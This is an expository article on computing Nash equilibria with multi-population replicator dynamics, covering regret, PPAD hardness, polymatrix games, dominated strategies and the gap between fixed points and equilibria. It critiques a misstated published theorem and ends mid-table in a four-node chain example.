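# Computing Nash equilibria with replicator dynamics in games with many players

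## Games with many players and what it means to compute an equilibrium

Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary biology of how the make-up of a population changes over time. Types that do better than the population average become more common, and types that do worse become rarer. In game theory, the types are strategies, and they do well by earning a high payoff. The model can also be used as a numerical method for finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by changing alone. Each player has a separate population of strategies, the better-paying strategies grow, and the proportions may settle at an equilibrium. Users of the method call it the evolutionary approach, or the approach of evolutionarily stable strategies.

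Much of the appeal of replicator dynamics lies in games with many players. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* that most published algorithms handle only two players. Simple learning rules such as replicator dynamics work for any number, though the survey classes them as heuristics with limited theory about whether they converge.

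### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has $n$ players, each with a finite set of choices called pure strategies. For simplicity, suppose every player has $c$ of them. The players choose at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. Two small games will serve as examples. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ; the winner receives 1 and the loser 0. (Many textbooks give the loser $-1$ instead, which changes only the numbers below.) In the coordination game, two players each choose A or B. Each receives 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently.

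A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. Write $x_{ih}$ for the probability that player $i$ plays pure strategy $h$. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies to which it gives positive probability, and a profile $x$ is a list of mixed strategies, one for each player. The players randomise independently, so the probability of a particular combination of choices $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ is a product, and player $i$'s expected payoff is

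$$u_i(x) = \sum_{s} \Big( \prod_{j=1}^{n} x_{j s_j} \Big)\, \pi_i(s),$$

where $\pi_i(s)$ is the entry for player $i$ in the payoff table. Now write $u_i(h, x_{-i})$ for what player $i$ expects from playing $h$ for certain while everyone else keeps to $x$. Grouping the terms of the sum by player $i$'s own choice gives

$$u_i(x) = \sum_{h} x_{ih}\, u_i(h, x_{-i}).$$

A player's payoff is therefore the average of what the player's pure strategies earn, weighted by the probabilities the player assigns to them.

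A profile $x$ is a Nash equilibrium if $u_i(h, x_{-i}) \le u_i(x)$ for every player $i$ and every pure strategy $h$. Checking pure deviations is enough, because the payoff of a mixed deviation is an average of the payoffs of pure deviations and cannot exceed the largest of them.

The averaging formula also gives a more practical test for equilibrium. If a strategy in a player's support earned less than the player's best available strategy, moving its probability to the best one would raise the player's average payoff, so the profile could not be an equilibrium. Hence **in equilibrium all strategies in a player's support earn the same, and no unused strategy earns more.** Conversely, if every player passes this test, nobody can gain by switching strategies, because each player already earns as much as any pure strategy would bring.

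The test shows that matching pennies has a single equilibrium, in which each player shows heads with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 1/2. If player 2 shows heads with probability $q$, player 1 earns $q$ from heads and $1-q$ from tails. If $q$ were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads, so player 2 would do best by always showing tails, which would make $q$ equal to 0, a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out $q$ below 1/2, and a symmetric argument shows that player 1 must also show heads with probability 1/2.

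The coordination game has three equilibria. Both players choosing A is one, since a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. Both choosing B is another, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, even though both would be better off if they both chose A. In the third, each player chooses A with probability 1/3, so both strategies have an expected payoff of 2/3 ($2 \times 1/3$ for A and $1 \times 2/3$ for B).

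Both pure equilibria of the coordination game are strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. A strict equilibrium is always pure. If a player played two strategies with positive probability, both would have to earn the same payoff, so the player could shift probability from one to the other at no loss. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium and therefore no strict one, which will be important for the behaviour of replicator dynamics.

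### Regret, for profiles that are not quite equilibria

A numerical method stops after finitely many steps, usually near an equilibrium at best, so its users need a measure of the remaining error. The regret of a profile is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone:

$$r(x) = \max_i \Big( \max_h u_i(h, x_{-i}) - u_i(x) \Big).$$

A profile's regret is zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If both players of the coordination game mix evenly, A earns 1, B earns 1/2 and the average is 3/4, so the regret is 1/4. Regret depends on the units of payoff, so theorists usually rescale games first. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which caps regret at 1. On that scale, the even mixture in the coordination game has regret 1/8.

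A profile can have small regret and still fail the support test. In the coordination game, suppose player 1 chooses B, and player 2 chooses B with probability 0.99 and A with probability 0.01. Player 2 could gain only 0.01 by dropping A, and player 1 could gain nothing, so the regret is 0.01. But A is in player 2's support and earns a full point less than B, however small its probability is. Replicator dynamics normally produces profiles like this, because it starts with every strategy in use and shrinks the probabilities of bad ones towards zero without reaching it. Regret is therefore the right measure at any finite step, and the support test applies to the limit. The difference is mostly harmless. For two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues report that Chen, Deng and Teng showed in 2009 how to quickly turn a profile with regret $\epsilon^2/8$ into one where every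 strategy in use earns within $\epsilon$ of the best.

### Polymatrix games

With many players the payoff table itself becomes a problem, since it needs $n c^n$ entries. Most applications of replicator dynamics with large $n$ avoid the table by assuming that players interact only in pairs. In a polymatrix game each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with the others. If the matrix $A_{ij}$ holds player $i$'s payoffs against player $j$, then

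$$u_i(h, x_{-i}) = \sum_{j \ne i} (A_{ij} x_j)_h .$$

The player must use the same mixed strategy in all of these encounters, and this ties the small games together.

A three-player game can have a strict pure equilibrium even when one of its component games has no pure equilibrium. In one example, player 1 plays the coordination game with player 2 and matching pennies with player 3, counting A as heads and B as tails. Player 1 wants to match both opponents, while player 3 wants to differ from player 1. If players 1 and 2 choose A and player 3 chooses B, player 1 earns 2 and would earn only 1 by switching to B. The other two would also earn less by switching, so the profile is a strict equilibrium. Reversing all three choices gives an equilibrium that is not strict, because player 1 earns 1 from B and would earn exactly 1 from A. An equilibrium allows such ties, but no unused strategy may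 earn more than the ones in use.

A polymatrix game is symmetric if the two players in every pair receive the same payoff from their encounter. The coordination game is the smallest example. The three-player game above is not symmetric because half of it is matching pennies. *Graph Transduction as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Erdem and Pelillo, 2012) used polymatrix games to classify data. Each data point is a player, each possible class is a pure strategy, and similar points earn payoff by choosing the same class. One of the paper's games had 3,970 players, each a newsgroup article, and a full payoff table for a game of that size would be too large to store.

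### How hard the general problem is

Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) points out that his proof is non-constructive. It relies on Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a suitable region to itself leaves some point fixed, and the theorem doesn't show how to find that point.

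An equilibrium always exists, so the usual way of showing that a problem is hard, which is based on asking whether a solution exists, does not apply. Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for search problems of this kind. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the definition, under which a problem belongs to PPAD if it can be quickly translated into a puzzle called End-of-the-Line. The puzzle uses a directed graph in which each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The graph is far too large to write down, but a short program computes the neighbours of any given node. The solver is given one node where a line begins and must find another endpoint, which exists because every line that begins must also end. Following the line from the given node will eventually reach an endpoint, but it may take exponentially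 many steps.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is in the class PPAD and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for games with four players, two teams independently proved it for three, and Chen and Deng then proved it for two. The precise result is about finding profiles with extremely small regret, because with three or more players the exact equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, and a computer can't write those out in full.

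So unless PPAD = P, no method, including replicator dynamics, finds an equilibrium of every game in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. Each step of replicator dynamics takes little computation, so if PPAD differs from P, there must be games on which it either fails to reach an equilibrium or needs more than polynomially many steps. PPAD-completeness alone does not determine which of these happens. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, observe that a rule whose steps take little computation could in principle always converge, but very slowly. They know of no such rule and conjecture that none exists unless P = PPAD.

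The result concerns the worst case over all games, so some special classes may still have fast methods. Linear programming solves two-player games with opposed interests, such as matching pennies. Random two-player games are also easy, and they make poor test cases because the even mixture is already close to an equilibrium. Li and colleagues report that when payoffs are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and each player has $c$ strategies, the even mixture has regret of at most about $\sqrt{\log c / c}$ with high probability once $c$ is large. For a thousand strategies that is roughly 0.08. Polymatrix games in general are not easy. Finding a particular equilibrium is harder still, since even with two players it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives a chosen pure strategy positive probability.

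Whether PPAD equals P is still open, although AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026. A proof that they differ would also show that P differs from NP, which was still an open question on 3 December according to the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, has forty entries on theoretical computer science. One concerns PPAD, and it strengthens the case for hardness. Combined with a theorem from 2016, it implies that even finding a profile where most players, though not necessarily all, have small regret is PPAD-hard in some polymatrix games with two strategies per player and at most three opponents each.

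Many hardness results for approximate equilibria assume a version of the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD. The original hypothesis was refuted in October, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. Deng and colleagues explain that this does not rule out the PPAD version, because the new algorithms reduce the exponent by only small factors and the PPAD version already allows for savings of that size. Assuming the PPAD version, they prove that for any fixed regret target below 1, such as 0.9 on a scale where no profile's regret can exceed 1, there is a number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm reaches the target in every game.

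The positive evidence that PPAD is hard comes largely from cryptography. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, list a decade of proofs, each showing that a fast algorithm for PPAD would break a cryptographic assumption. A 2026 result of Choudhuri, among the latest, is based on the Short Integer Solution problem, a standard hard problem about lattices.

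### The evolutionary approach

The following sections examine the approach as Erdem and Pelillo state it. Every player starts at the uniform mixture, with probability $1/c$ on each pure strategy. The procedure then repeatedly raises the probability of strategies that earn more than the player's current average and lowers the probability of those that earn less, until the profile stops changing. The limit is the candidate equilibrium. In their application, the strategy with the highest probability at the limit is the class of the data point. In the coordination game, the uniform start gives A a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of 1/2, so both players shift towards A. This raises A's payoff and lowers B's, and the process converges to the equilibrium where both choose A. In matching pennies, the uniform start is already the equilibrium, so the probabilities don't change.

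Erdem and Pelillo also name three alternatives. Simplicial subdivision cuts the space of profiles into small cells and follows a path through them to a cell that contains an approximate equilibrium. Continuation methods start with a game whose equilibrium is easy to find and track that equilibrium while changing the game step by step into the one to be solved. Support enumeration selects a set of strategies for each player, solves the equations that give each player's selected strategies equal payoffs, and checks that no unused strategy earns more.

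## The replicator equation with one population for each player

Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the replicator equation to add an explicit model of change to the biologist John Maynard Smith's theory of animal conflict. In their model, the members of one large population meet at random and play a two-player game. Each individual plays one pure strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring. Its payoff is the number of offspring it produces per unit of time. Generations overlap, so the number of individuals playing each strategy changes continuously.

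### From growing numbers to changing shares

Let $N_h$ be the number of individuals playing strategy $h$, let $N$ be the size of the whole population, and let $f_h$ be the current payoff of $h$. The share of $h$ is $x_h = N_h/N$. Numbers grow at a rate equal to payoff, so $\dot N_h = f_h N_h$, where the dot marks a rate of change over time. Adding up over all strategies gives $\dot N = \bar f N$, where $\bar f = \sum_h x_h f_h$ is the average payoff. The quotient rule then gives the rate of change of the share:

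$$\dot x_h = \frac{\dot N_h}{N} - \frac{N_h}{N}\cdot\frac{\dot N}{N} = x_h\,(f_h - \bar f).$$

A strategy can therefore lose share while the number of individuals using it grows. If half the population earns 2 and the other half earns 1, both halves grow, but the second half's share falls at a rate of $\tfrac12(1 - \tfrac32) = -\tfrac14$. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Weibull, 1995) adds a background birth rate and a death rate, which are the same for every strategy and so cancel when the average is subtracted.

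The version with a separate population for each player is due to Taylor, who proposed it in 1979. Every encounter brings together one individual from each population. The share of population $i$ that plays $h$ is the probability $x_{ih}$, so the state of all the populations together is a profile. The multi-population replicator equation is

$$\dot x_{ih} = x_{ih}\,\big(u_i(h, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big).$$

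Individuals never meet members of their own population, so the payoffs of player $i$'s pure strategies depend only on the strategy shares in the other populations. In the one-population model, by contrast, a strategy that spreads changes its own payoff directly. Weibull shows that if a two-player game is symmetric and both populations start with the same shares, the two populations' shares stay equal and follow the one-population equation.

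The coordination game is an example. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 chooses A and $q$ the probability that player 2 does. Strategy A earns player 1 $2q$ and B earns $1-q$, so the equations are

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(3q-1), \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(3p-1).$$

From the uniform start $p = q = 1/2$, both probabilities initially rise at a rate of 1/8 and reach 0.99 after about 3.3 time units. If both players start at the same probability below 1/3, they move to B instead.

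### The log-ratio form

Dividing the replicator equation by $x_{ih}$ gives the growth rate of a strategy, which is also the rate of change of $\ln x_{ih}$. Subtracting the growth rate of another strategy $k$ of the same player removes the average payoff:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_{ih}}{x_{ik}} = u_i(h, x_{-i}) - u_i(k, x_{-i}).$$

The odds between two strategies depend only on the difference between their payoffs. Papers on evolutionary game theory often use the logarithms of these odds instead of the probabilities, as *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) does for polymatrix games.

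A player's probabilities continue to sum to one, because their rates of change add up to $\sum_h x_{ih}u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(x) = 0$. A strategy with probability zero has a rate of change of zero, so it stays at zero. A strategy with positive probability cannot reach zero in finite time, because its growth rate cannot fall below minus the range of the player's payoffs.

A face of the space of profiles is the set of profiles that use only certain strategies, and every face is invariant. The evolutionary approach starts in the interior because a strategy left out at the start stays out, even if it would have the highest payoff. The run may then stop at a profile that is not an equilibrium. Invariance is useful, however, in Erdem and Pelillo's classification game, where some data points have a known class and a player who starts with probability 1 on that class keeps it throughout.

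Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the dynamics, because the constant cancels in the difference. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number changes only the speed at which the system follows its paths. The textbook version of matching pennies, where the loser gets $-1$, therefore has the same paths as the 0-and-1 version but follows them twice as fast.

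Scaling up only one player's payoffs does not change the game's equilibria, but it makes that player move faster, which can change which equilibrium the process reaches. In the coordination game, start player 1 at $p = 0.2$ and player 2 at $q = 0.5$. Player 1 moves towards A and player 2 towards B, and the outcome depends on whether $p$ or $q$ crosses 1/3 first. With the original payoffs, $p$ crosses first and both players end at A. If player 2's payoffs are doubled, $q$ crosses first and both end at B.

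### Strictly dominated strategies vanish

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy of the same player, pure or mixed, earns more whatever the other players do. No Nash equilibrium uses such a strategy. Akin proved in 1980 that the probability of a strictly dominated strategy goes to zero under the replicator equation from any interior start. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) gives a short proof using logarithms.

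Suppose first that a pure strategy $h$ dominates $k$. Payoffs are continuous and the space of profiles is closed and bounded, so the payoff advantage of $h$ over $k$ is always at least some $\varepsilon > 0$. The log ratio of $h$ to $k$ then grows by at least $\varepsilon$ per unit of time. Since $x_{ih}$ cannot exceed 1, $x_{ik}$ is at most a constant times $e^{-\varepsilon t}$.

Domination by a mixed strategy needs one more step. Take a player with three strategies whose opponent chooses left or right:

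| Strategy | Payoff against left | Payoff against right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 9 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

An even mixture of the first two strategies earns 5 against anything, so it dominates the third, although neither does so alone. The third strategy's probability can still grow for a while, for example when the opponent plays left and the player mostly uses the second strategy, because the average payoff is then near 1. But the quantity $\tfrac12\ln x_1 + \tfrac12\ln x_2 - \ln x_3$ rises at exactly $5 - 4 = 1$ per unit of time, whatever the opponent does. From a uniform start this gives $x_3 = \sqrt{x_1x_2}\,e^{-t}$, which is at most $\tfrac12e^{-t}$. After 5 time units the third strategy has a probability of at most 0.0034.

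The argument does not require the process to converge, so dominated strategies disappear even if the other probabilities keep fluctuating. In 1992, Samuelson and Zhang extended the result to strategies that become dominated after other dominated strategies are eliminated.

This result does not extend to weak domination, where the better strategy is sometimes only equally good. In Weibull's example, a firm chooses whether to enter a market, and an incumbent chooses whether to fight or yield. Fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff if the firm enters and makes no difference if it stays out. The probability of fighting always falls, but selection against fighting weakens as entry becomes less likely. If entry dies out quickly enough, fighting keeps a positive probability in the limit.

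### Accumulated payoffs and the softmax

Integrating the log-ratio equation solves for the probabilities. Let $U_{ih}(t) = \int_0^t u_i(h, x_{-i}(s))\,ds$ be the payoff that strategy $h$ would have accumulated by time $t$. Then

$$x_{ih}(t) = \frac{x_{ih}(0)\,e^{U_{ih}(t)}}{\sum_k x_{ik}(0)\,e^{U_{ik}(t)}}.$$

If a player starts with uniform probabilities, the initial probabilities cancel, and the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its accumulated payoff. This map from scores to probabilities is called the softmax or logit map. The formula doesn't give the probabilities directly, because the accumulated payoffs depend on how all the other players' strategies change over time.

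The replicator equation has a closed-form solution when the payoff difference is constant. Suppose a player has two strategies, the first always earns 1 more than the second, and both start at probability 0.5. The probability of the first is then $e^t/(e^t+1)$, which is about 0.993 after 5 time units and 0.99995 after 10. With the same advantage, a strategy that starts at 0.01 takes $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ time units to reach one half.

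Each player therefore needs only the payoffs of their own strategies, and not the payoff tables of the others. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, analyse a single player who faces an arbitrary stream of payoffs, which may come from opponents or from nature. They show that the player does nearly as well on average as with any fixed strategy. Integrating the growth rate of $h$ gives

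$$\int_0^t \big(u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big)\,ds = \ln\frac{x_{ih}(t)}{x_{ih}(0)} \le \ln c$$

from a uniform start over $c$ strategies. Over a run of length $t$, the player's average payoff falls short of that of any fixed strategy by at most $\ln c / t$. With three strategies and 100 time units, this is about 0.011. The bound applies to averages over the run, so the profile at any given moment may still be far from an equilibrium.

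The softmax form also links the equation to learning algorithms. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) derives the exponential update by accumulating payoffs in finite steps instead of continuously. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) treats the equation as an integrator followed by a softmax, and studies variants that add another signal to the accumulated payoffs, for example to anticipate changes in payoffs. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, describe formal connections between the equation and reinforcement learning methods such as Q-learning.

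### Best-reply dynamics and fictitious play

Best-reply dynamics are easy to confuse with the replicator equation. In best-reply dynamics, a small fraction of each population switches at every moment to a strategy that is best against the current profile. If $b_i$ is that best reply, then $\dot x_i = b_i - x_i$. The speed does not depend on the size of the advantage, so a best reply that is better by 0.001 attracts players as quickly as one that is better by 10. An unused strategy can also enter immediately if it is the best reply. Starting from the even mixture in the coordination game, both players move towards A with $p = 1 - \tfrac12e^{-t}$ and reach 0.99 after about 3.9 time units.

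In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, players choose strategies in discrete rounds. As Wellman and colleagues describe it, each player chooses a best response to the belief that the others will play each strategy with the same frequency as in the past. *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021) shows that fictitious play is a discretised form of best-reply dynamics.

The replicator equation applies a softmax to accumulated payoffs. An accumulated payoff is $t$ times an average payoff, so this is also a softmax of average payoffs that becomes sharper as $t$ grows. Payoff-based fictitious play picks the strategy with the highest average payoff. Hofbauer and colleagues use this similarity to show that in two-player games the time average of a replicator path approximately follows fictitious play.

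With three or more players the result can fail, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. Suppose players 2 and 3 switch between A and B in step, each playing A half the time. They are then both on A half the time, whereas independent play at the same frequencies would put them both on A a quarter of the time. The result does hold for games in which payoffs are linear in the others' strategies, such as polymatrix games.

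### Imitation and payoff-monotonic dynamics

Sandholm's survey *Evolutionary Game Theory* derives the replicator equation from imitation rather than biology. From time to time, an individual looks at a random member of the same population and, if that member's strategy has a higher payoff, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. In one population, the net flow into strategy $h$ is $x_h\sum_k x_k(f_h - f_k)$, which equals $x_h(f_h - \bar f)$. With several populations, the same reasoning applies to each separately. An absent strategy stays absent because there is nobody to copy it from.

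Erdem and Pelillo treat the equation as one of a wider family of imitation dynamics, where the rate of copying depends on the payoff difference through an increasing function $\phi$. Choosing $\phi(z) = z$ in their formula gives the replicator equation at twice the speed.

All of these are payoff-monotonic dynamics, in which a player's strategies with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates. The same log-ratio argument shows that monotonicity eliminates any strategy strictly dominated by a pure strategy, but monotonicity does not guarantee elimination when the dominating strategy is mixed.

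The three-strategy example shows why. Suppose growth rates depend on the logarithm of payoff. This preserves the ranking of pure strategies, so the dynamics is still payoff-monotonic. If the opponent spends equal time on left and right, the first two strategies grow at an average of $\tfrac12(\ln 9 + \ln 1) \approx 1.10$ and the third at $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The third strategy takes over, although it is dominated, because its payoff is constant and the logarithm penalises variation in payoff.

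Here the opponent's behaviour was chosen to produce the effect. In 1996, Hofbauer and Weibull found a four-strategy game in which the population itself generates the fluctuations. Viossat shows that among dynamics where growth depends on some increasing function of payoff, only linear functions, which give the replicator equation, eliminate every dominated strategy, including mixed ones. Elimination also requires growth to depend on expected payoff. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) replaces expected payoff with a quantity that is linear in the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities, and finds that this can reverse strict dominance.

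### Maynard Smith's version

Maynard Smith used a version of the equation that divides by the player's average payoff:

$$\dot x_{ih} = x_{ih}\,\frac{u_i(h, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)}{u_i(x)}.$$

Weibull calls this the adjusted replicator dynamics. It requires positive average payoffs. Strictly dominated strategies still vanish, because the division only rescales each player's speed. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change the paths, but adding a constant does. The reverse is true of the standard equation.

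With one population, dividing by the average payoff changes only how fast the population moves along a path. With several populations, each is divided by its own average, which changes the players' relative speeds and therefore the paths. The paths stay the same if all players always receive the same payoff, as in the coordination game.

The standard and adjusted equations behave differently in matching pennies. Weibull shows that under the standard equation the probabilities circle the equilibrium on closed curves. The player who is losing on average moves towards the even mixture while the winning player moves away from it. The adjusted equation divides by average payoff, which speeds up the loser relative to the winner, so the path spirals inwards to the equilibrium. Adding a large constant to all payoffs makes the two averages nearly equal and weakens this effect. Erdem and Pelillo's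 ratio update is a single step of length one along the adjusted equation, not the standard one.

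## Fixed points, limits and Nash equilibria

A run of replicator dynamics ends when the strategy profile stops changing. Whether the final profile can be taken as a Nash equilibrium depends on where the run started. A fixed point is a profile that the dynamics leaves unchanged. An interior limit is a profile that some trajectory starting in the interior approaches over time, where the interior is the set of profiles in which every player plays every pure strategy with positive probability. Every interior limit is a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point. Neither statement holds in reverse, although two papers that use the method to solve large games state a reversed version as a theorem.

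### What the fixed points are

The replicator equation leaves a strategy's probability unchanged exactly when that probability is zero or the strategy earns the player's average payoff. So a profile is a fixed point if and only if, for each player, all strategies in the support earn the same payoff.

A strategy profile is a fixed point of the replicator dynamics exactly when, for each player, all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no unused strategy earns more, so every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point. An interior fixed point has no unused strategies, so it is also a Nash equilibrium.

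The ratio update has the same fixed points as long as average payoffs are positive. It multiplies each probability by the strategy's payoff divided by the average, and this factor equals 1 exactly when the strategy's payoff equals the average.

*Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) calls a fixed point a "restricted equilibrium", meaning a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game that contains only the strategies played with positive probability. An unused strategy may have a much higher payoff, but the payoff of a strategy with probability zero has no effect on the dynamics.

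In a pure profile, each player uses only one strategy, which therefore earns that player's average payoff, so all $c^n$ pure profiles are fixed points whatever the payoffs are. The coordination game has five fixed points: its four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium where both players choose A with probability 1/3. Three of the five are equilibria. Matching pennies also has five, but only the even mixture is an equilibrium. Erdem and Pelillo's newsgroup game has four classes. Even with 50 articles labelled in advance, the other 3,920 players have $4^{3920}$ pure profiles, a number with 2,361 digits, and all of these profiles are fixed points.

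Weibull describes these pure fixed points as an artifact of the model, which leaves out mutation.

Some convergence proofs have mistakenly treated fixed points as equilibria. Bournez and Cohen (2018), in *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms*, study a randomised relative of replicator dynamics. In each round, one randomly chosen player draws a strategy, observes its cost, and moves some probability towards it, moving more if the cost was low. They point out that an earlier published theorem about a similar process is incorrect, because the process may converge to fixed points that are not equilibria.

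### Why interior limits are equilibria

Suppose that a trajectory starts in the interior and converges to a profile $x^*$, and suppose that $x^*$ is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some player $i$ has a strategy $h$ that earns more than the player's average there:

$$u_i(h, x^*_{-i}) - u_i(x^*) = 2\delta > 0 .$$

Payoffs are continuous and the trajectory approaches $x^*$, so after some time $T$ the difference is always at least $\delta$. From then on $h$ grows at a rate of at least $\delta$, which gives

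$$x_{ih}(t) \ge x_{ih}(T)\, e^{\delta (t-T)} .$$

The probability $x_{ih}(T)$ is positive, because a strategy that starts with positive probability cannot reach zero in finite time. The right-hand side therefore eventually exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. So $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof requires a starting point in the interior. If $x_{ih}$ were zero at the start, the right-hand side would stay zero and there would be no contradiction. The same proof works for the ratio update. After enough steps, each step would multiply the probability of $h$ by at least $1 + \delta'$ for some fixed $\delta' > 0$, so the probability would again exceed 1.

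*Higher Order Game Dynamics* proves a slightly stronger statement, in which the trajectory need not converge. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every neighbourhood of it contains an interior trajectory that never leaves that neighbourhood. If the profile were not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy would earn at least some $\varepsilon > 0$ more than a strategy in use at the profile, throughout a small neighbourhood. The ratio of its probability to that of the strategy in use would then grow without bound along any interior trajectory that stayed there. But the strategy in use keeps a probability close to its positive value at the profile, so the ratio is bounded.

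Weibull proves the result more generally, for every smooth enough dynamics in which, whenever some of a player's strategies earn more than the player's average, at least one of them grows. This covers the imitation dynamics described earlier. Under some of these dynamics, though, an equilibrium is not always a fixed point. In Weibull's example, player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 receives the same payoff whatever happens. The condition doesn't restrict how a population changes when all its strategies earn the same, so Weibull lets player 2's population drift towards the first strategy. Then the only fixed points are the four pure profiles, although the game has infinitely many equilibria.

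The theorem can rule out fixed points as final states. *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* (2019) uses it this way to work out where interior trajectories of a four-strategy game end up. There are several candidate fixed points, and the paper discards those that are not Nash equilibria.

The theorem assumes that the trajectory converges, which it may not. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) constructs a single-population game with seven strategies and one equilibrium, in which almost every interior trajectory eliminates all the strategies that the equilibrium uses. These trajectories keep cycling among other strategies and have no limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

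The other limitation concerns players whose strategy is set in advance, such as the labelled data points in Erdem and Pelillo's game. These players start with probability 1 on their class, so the run starts in the interior of the game among the unlabelled players, but not in the interior of the full game. In the smaller game, the labelled players only add constants to the payoff table. The limit of the run is an equilibrium of this smaller game, but a labelled player might still gain by switching class. Erdem and Pelillo accept this because they do not treat labelled players as maximising a payoff.

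### The published "if and only if"

Erdem and Pelillo justify their use of replicator dynamics with a theorem. They state that a profile is the limit of a trajectory from the interior if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. They also state that a strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable, which means that all trajectories starting near it stay close and converge to it. They introduce the theorem by remarking that the fixed points of the equation are Nash equilibria, and they refer to Weibull's book for the proof.

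Khoroshiltseva, Palmieri and colleagues (2024) state the same theorem almost word for word in *Nash Meets Wertheimer*. They use replicator dynamics to assemble jigsaw puzzles in which the only clues are the lines drawn on the pieces. The pieces are players, their possible positions and rotations are pure strategies, and two pieces earn payoff if their lines continue each other. They add that interior limits are in "one-to-one correspondence" with Nash equilibria, give this as their reason for choosing the method, and also cite Weibull.

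Weibull's own theorem, in the fifth chapter of the book, gives three sufficient conditions for a profile to be a Nash equilibrium, without their converses: it is an interior fixed point, trajectories that start near it stay near it, or it is the limit of some interior trajectory. A few pages later, the book states that a profile is asymptotically stable under the standard replicator equation if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Erdem and Pelillo instead give an "if and only if" statement about limits and a one-way statement about strict equilibria. Perhaps they transferred the "if and only if" from one statement to the other by mistake.

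Other authors quote the result correctly. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, gives the version for one population and states each part in one direction. Evolutionary game theorists often call these results a folk theorem. The survey *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) says that the converse is not true, and another survey, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, says that "none of the converse statements hold in general".

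The algorithm needs only the true half of the theorem, that the limit of any convergent interior run is an equilibrium. Erdem and Pelillo's uniform starting point is in the interior, so if the process converges, the limit is an equilibrium. They state this conclusion in a footnote, but they base it on having reached a fixed point, when it depends on the interior start. The other half of the theorem is false because some equilibria are not the limit of any interior run. This matters to anyone who tries different starting points to find a particular equilibrium, or all of them.

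### A chain of four nodes

A small game of the kind Erdem and Pelillo study refutes the false half. Four nodes form a chain. The links between nodes 1 and 2 and between nodes 2 and 3 have weight 1, and the link between nodes 3 and 4 has weight 0.5. Each node has label A or B, and two linked nodes each receive the weight of their link if their labels match. Node 1 always has label A and node 4 always has label B, so only nodes 2 and 3 choose.

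Let $p$ be the probability that node 2 chooses A and $q$ the probability that node 3 does. Node 2 earns $1 + q$ from A, because node 1 always agrees and node 3 agrees with probability $q$. It earns $1 - q$ from B. Node 3 earns $p$ from A and $(1-p) + 0.5$ from B. The replicator equations are therefore

$$\dot p = 2q\,p(1-p), \qquad \dot q = (2p - 1.5)\,q(1-q) .$$

All four pure profiles are fixed points, and the payoffs show which of them are equilibria. The table also includes one mixed profile.

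| Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 2 earns from A, from B | Node 3 earns from A, from B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2, 0 | 1, 0.5 | Strict equilibrium |
| A | B | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | Fixed point only; node 3 would gain 0.5 |
| B | A | 2, 0 | 0, 1.5 | Fixed point only; both nodes would gain |
| B | B | 1, 1 | 0, 1.5 | Equilibrium, not strict |
| A with probability 3/4 | B | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | Equilibrium, not strict |

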